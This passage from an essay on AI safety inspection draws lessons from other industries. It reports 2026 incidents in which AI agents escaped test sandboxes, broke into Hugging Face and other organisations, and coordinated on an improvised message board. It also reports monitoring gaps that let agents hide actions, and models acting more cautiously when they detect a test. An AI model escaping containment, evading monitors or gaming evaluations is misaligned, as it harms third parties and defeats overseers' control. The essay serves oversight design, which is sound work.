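Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work, depends on the auditors' skill and can fall under the influence of senior managers. The company employs the auditors, so its executives may be able to affect their pay, budget and careers, as Boeing's managers could with the staff who acted for the FAA. Giving the board sole power to appoint, pay and dismiss the head of internal audit would reduce that influence, provided the board is willing to disagree with the chief executive.

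## Which lessons carry over to AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both learned in July 2026 that a safety control they relied on had not been working. When developers measure how well a model can hack, they switch off the safeguards that would normally make it refuse and run it in a *sandbox*, a set of computers meant to have no connection to the outside world. The sandbox is then the main protection for everyone else's computers.

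### Two sandboxes that leaked

Irregular, an outside partner, ran some of the computers for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access and asked to find a secret hidden on a fictional network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two firms had misunderstood each other, and some of the machines were online. Three models got into the systems of three real organisations. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines.

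Anthropic began looking for these break-ins after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, and found them on 23 and 24 July. The earliest dates from April, so the fault went undetected for at least twelve weeks. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the AI agents inside them could fetch software from an online company server. Agents found flaws in the server and used it to escape the sandboxes. OpenAI's technical report dates the first escape to 26 May, during the training of new models, and an OpenAI team saw some of the forbidden access around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.

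The server crashed on 4 July. Staff discovered the next day that agents had taken control of it, and then rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had escaped again by another route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarms went off again on 19 July. The next day, 55 days after the first escape, its staff connected the two events, partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials.

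No inspection body found the fault in either the Anthropic or the OpenAI case. Anthropic's was purely a hidden failure, since nobody knew the machines were online. OpenAI's also began as a hidden failure, but then people saw warnings and let the work continue, as NASA did with the O-rings.

### What inspectors could detect

Anthropic's staff searched the records of 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Only six runs were involved, so a reviewer choosing records at random would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six. A small program that tried to contact an outside machine from inside each sandbox would probably have found the open connection on its first attempt. The advice to test a control directly, before its failure causes harm, therefore carries over well.

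AI developers have to test their controls much more often than submarine operators do. A submarine's hull valve changes little in a year, whereas OpenAI's report describes security gaps that open when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. If a sandbox develops two hidden failures a year, it will be open more than half the time with yearly checks, about 21 per cent of the time with quarterly checks, 8 per cent with monthly checks and 2 per cent with weekly checks.

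An open sandbox is also more dangerous than a seized emergency pump, because the pump matters only in an emergency. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents stuck on tasks that may have no solution kept looking for ways around them, so they were likely to find any gap before an inspector did. Quarterly checks would give them about 78 days a year to do so.

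A sandbox can also become less secure without being changed, because a better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed. Developers should therefore retest it with each new model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining occasional deep reviews with reviews after major changes and continuous automatic checks. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when any of them stopped being true, much as a submarine's valve loses its certification when a fitter opens it.

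How much a safety control covers matters as much for AI as for fire doors. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of internal traffic from its more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. They also found two settings that could switch monitoring off for new agents. A manager who saw no alarms could have learned little from that about the other 6 to 25 per cent of traffic.

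A further difficulty is that models may behave differently when they detect a test. The journalist Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, so evaluators have lost one way of noticing when this happens.

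Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. It noted that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack, but concluded that it was still in a simulation. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave outside it, and bad behaviour is also hard to interpret when the model mistakes the real world for a test.

Hospital staff also behave better when surveyors are present, and airlines responded to a similar problem by observing ordinary flights. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Observing ordinary flights had the same limitation, which is why airlines kept their check flights.

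Inspectors can test a control outside the model, such as a sandbox, much as they would test a pump, because it cannot behave better when an inspector is there. When they test a control trained into the model, such as its refusal to help with an attack, they have to allow for the possibility that the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it.

Inspectors also need a requirement to compare practice with, and Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues proposed something like a building code for automated systems, but acknowledged that nobody had written one. Without a requirement, a finding is only the inspector's opinion, and the company can reasonably dispute it. Inspectors could sensibly begin with controls that have an obvious requirement. For example, they can already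 inspect against "No test can reach a machine outside this list", but they can't inspect against "The model will not deceive its users" until somebody specifies how to measure it.

AI developers also lack a long accident record from which to estimate how often controls fail. The rate of two failures a year used above is only an assumption. A year without an escape would let a company rule out only rates above about three a year, and its next model might be better at escaping.

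AI developers have an advantage over reactor operators because they have many more near misses to study. METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major companies. It wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Falco and colleagues wanted AI systems to carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. Anthropic's 141,006 records show that a developer may already have one, but outside investigators have no general right to read it.

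### What inspection could deter

The prospect of inspection changes what people choose to do, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular chose to leave the machines online. Deterrence could have helped only earlier, by making a manager more willing to spend time checking the connection.

Outside evaluators give that manager a weak incentive to keep up the checks, because they cannot impose fines and a break-in may mostly harm other companies. Skipping checks also saves time for developers who are racing each other. In the inspection game, this means the gain from neglect is large and the expected loss is small. The EU's power to impose fines would help if the European Commission used it against companies whose controls fail.

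Evaluators who work in the building may still make people more careful, as surveyors seem to in hospitals. But that effect could be short-lived, and one of OpenAI's agreements lasts only six weeks and another only four months. When hospitals stopped monitoring individuals' hand washing, compliance fell below its original level. Nobody knows whether engineers would respond the same way, but the possibility is a reason to prefer a small permanent team to a series of large pilots.

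A developer cannot deter a model with a fine, but it can retrain one that inspectors catch misbehaving. If it trains the model on the inspectors' test, the model may learn only to pass that test, like a missile crew memorising the answers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria from such gaming. Evaluators could hide some tests from the people who train the model.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own records within two days. In the American workplace studies, by contrast, researchers detected no effect of an inspection on neighbouring workplaces owned by other firms. Anthropic's response is a single case, but it suggests that publishing details of a fault can lead competitors to look for the same one even if they don't fear an inspection.

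### Who decides what inspectors see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the team that saw forbidden access in May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI described both in its own report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made them its main story. But OpenAI examined its own staff's conduct itself and left the outside evaluators to examine the agents. AI developers could easily copy the practice of letting inspectors set the scope of an inspection from older industries, because it requires no new science and a company would only have to let the evaluators choose the dates.

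Finding enough good inspectors is harder. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. METR has six people at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs calls the access a real step but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell sells security services, but his point about numbers is sound. A team that small has to choose a few controls to inspect and be open about which ones it left out.

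Many of the people qualified to inspect AI developers have worked for them or may want to. The Navy's examining boards and INPO also relied on insiders, but Rickover chose the boards' members, and INPO is backed by an insurer and a regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. This would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make qualified inspectors even scarcer.

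Evaluators can save labour by having AI agents read the records, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. If the agents run on the developer's own model, however, they may miss the same problems as the system they are inspecting. A model from another company would be more independent, but a developer may not want a competitor's model reading its files.

Trade secrets limit what inspectors of AI developers can disclose, a problem reactor inspectors rarely face. A competitor would have learned nothing useful from the clogged filter at Davis-Besse, for example. After the study of OpenAI's monitoring, the company received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

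INPO also keeps its reports secret, but its insurer and the NRC can act on what it finds, whereas AI evaluators have no such partners. If an evaluator's report must stay secret, someone with power over the company needs to see it in full. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending it to the board and sometimes to a regulator.

Inspectors who hold secrets become targets for theft. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive in either case. Small nonprofits will have to spend more on security as their access grows. During the OpenAI study, the evaluators worked on company devices that never left the building, which protects secrets but makes evaluators depend on the company's equipment.

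### Paying for the inspection

The Gujarat experiment changed how factories' auditors were chosen and paid, and parts of that reform would suit AI developers. Companies could pay into a common fund, whose managers would choose the evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because there are few of them and they have different specialities. But the managers could still choose at random which control an evaluator tests and in which week.

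The second measurements used in Gujarat carry over to anything that two teams can measure separately, such as whether a sandbox is open. They are much less useful for checking a judgement such as "the risk is low". Brundage and colleagues want a body that would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, with the government approving its standards.

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture, which Anthropic is paying to evaluate it, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since their December 2025 partnership. The letter's rule would be simple to enforce but would exclude many of the large firms that could supply staff quickly.

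Falco and colleagues took financial auditing as their model. American companies pay their own auditors, yet investors generally trust the results because the auditors apply common accounting rules that a regulator requires companies to follow. The system can still fail, as it did at Enron. AI auditors do not yet have comparable rules, so letting developers pay their own evaluators is riskier than letting companies pay their auditors.

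### Stopping and restarting

After finding the fault on 5 July, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the server, removed the credentials that agents had shared and told the manufacturer about the flaw. They did not establish whether agents could still get out another way, and testing resumed within two days. The leaders handling the incident had not understood the importance of the message board, although another team had seen agents using it in May. Like the managers who approved the next shuttle flight, they corrected or explained the damage they saw without going back to the original requirement.

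Since then OpenAI has changed its rule for alarms raised by software that reads its models' reasoning. It now expects staff called to an alarm to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff therefore need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as on 27 June. SUBSAFE reversed the burden of proof in the same way. OpenAI is also building tools to shut tests down quickly and deciding who can approve a restart. The people with these powers all work for OpenAI, and its plan does not mention sending the alarms to outside evaluators or letting them stop a test.

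OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have called in its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident. A fairer test would be whether the monitoring catches something its designers have not seen.

The power to stop work may suit AI developers better than it suited NASA. Pausing a hacking test can delay work by a few hours, while holding a shuttle on the ground could delay a whole programme. Pausing the training of a leading model is far more disruptive than pausing a test, so a company could reasonably give evaluators the power to stop a test long before it lets them stop a training run.

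### Whether the practices would become ritual

Some sceptics doubt that AI developers should borrow safety practices from aviation or nuclear power. Pilots can use checklists because people understand in detail what makes a flight safe. AI researchers lack a comparable understanding of AI, so a checklist would cover whatever was easiest to write down. Staff would notice that nothing happened when they skipped an item and would gradually stop taking the rest seriously, which is the drift the checklist was meant to prevent.

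There is good evidence that checks can become a formality, even in industries that understand their hazards. The missile wing at Minot spent more than 100 days of one year on inspections and exercises. Nurses checking each other's doses almost never did so independently. Brundage and colleagues favour audits but also fear that they could become a "checkbox exercise". The danger is greatest for questions about a model's intentions or likely behaviour, where an auditor may find it easier to check that a document exists than to decide whether it is correct.

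The opposing view is that outsiders do not need a mature science to look at a control, stop unsafe work and check that faults are fixed. The study of OpenAI's monitoring supports the part about looking at controls. In three weeks, two outsiders with no agreed standard found faults that the company had missed, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The US Navy did not fully understand its ultrasonic test in 1962 either, but the test still revealed bad joints on Thresher.

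Access is not enough by itself. NRC inspectors could go almost anywhere at Davis-Besse and knew about the clogged filters, but they did not see the corrosion under the deposits. AI companies have barely tried giving evaluators the power to stop tests or having them verify fixes. No evaluator has announced that it can stop a test. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

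Sceptics who expect inspections to become ritual are probably right about some controls and wrong about others. An inspection is unlikely to become ritual as long as inspectors operate the control themselves and someone has to act on the result. An AI developer could meet both conditions now for its sandboxes, but it may not be able to meet even the first for claims about what a model intends.

### A year of inspecting one control

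A developer inspecting the isolation of its test environments might start by writing down the requirement that nothing inside a sandbox can reach a machine outside an approved list. It would then draw a boundary around everything that could break this rule, including shared servers and computers that partners run. One named manager would be responsible for everything inside the boundary, so that two firms don't each rely on the other to enforce the rule.

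| When | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use, and after any change or new model | A program inside the sandbox tries to reach outside machines | The developer's engineers, with results going to the evaluator |
| Every day | The same program runs automatically | The developer |
| Once a month, on a day the evaluator chooses | The evaluator secretly opens a harmless connection and times how long the alarm takes | The outside evaluator |
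| Every quarter | Specialists try to break out with the developer's strongest model | An outside team that did not build the sandbox |
| Every quarter | The evaluator picks past alarms at random and checks what people did about them | The outside evaluator |
| Once a year | Full audit, including partners' computers and private interviews with staff | Outside evaluators, reporting to the board |

If two faults again appear each year, the daily program detects 70 per cent of them, and quarterly break-out tests find the rest, the sandbox will be open about 7 per cent of the time, or 27 days a year. Running the program every hour would reduce that by less than a day. Improving the program to detect 85 per cent of faults would reduce it to 14 days. If the program still detected 70 per cent but break-out tests took place only once a year, the sandbox would be open for about 91 days.

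The monthly planted faults test the alarm. If the alarm catches all twelve in a year, the evaluator can rule out only a miss rate above 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Planting one automatically every week would lower that limit to about 6 per cent if the alarm caught them all.

The break-out test is dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face and the three break-ins by Anthropic's models all happened during tests of hacking ability. The team should use a copy of the sandbox with no physical connection to the internet, and have someone who can cut the power watch the test. The copy must include the shared servers, or the test will miss routes like the one OpenAI's agents used.

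Any failed check stops testing in that sandbox and in every other sandbox that shares the faulty part. The evaluator can order the stop, and the manager responsible for the tests cannot waive it. Before work restarts, the evaluator repeats the failed check and looks for other ways out of the sandbox. Under this rule, rebuilding the server would not have been enough for OpenAI to restart its tests on 7 July. If a fault remains unresolved for 30 days, the evaluator reports it to the board.

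Once the developer had fixed the faults, the evaluator would publish how many checks it had made, how many faults it had found and how long each had lasted. These figures would not reveal how the company trains its models.

The plan would take 158 working days a year for each control, or nearly three-quarters of one person's time, if the planted faults take 24 days, the break-out tests 80, the alarm reviews 24 and the yearly audit 30. Six evaluators doing nothing else could cover about eight controls, so they would have to choose the most important ones.

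After a year, the developer could replace the guess of two faults with its own count. If the checks had found six, the sandbox would be open about 20 per cent of the time with quarterly break-out tests, and the developer would need monthly tests to cut that to about 8 per cent.
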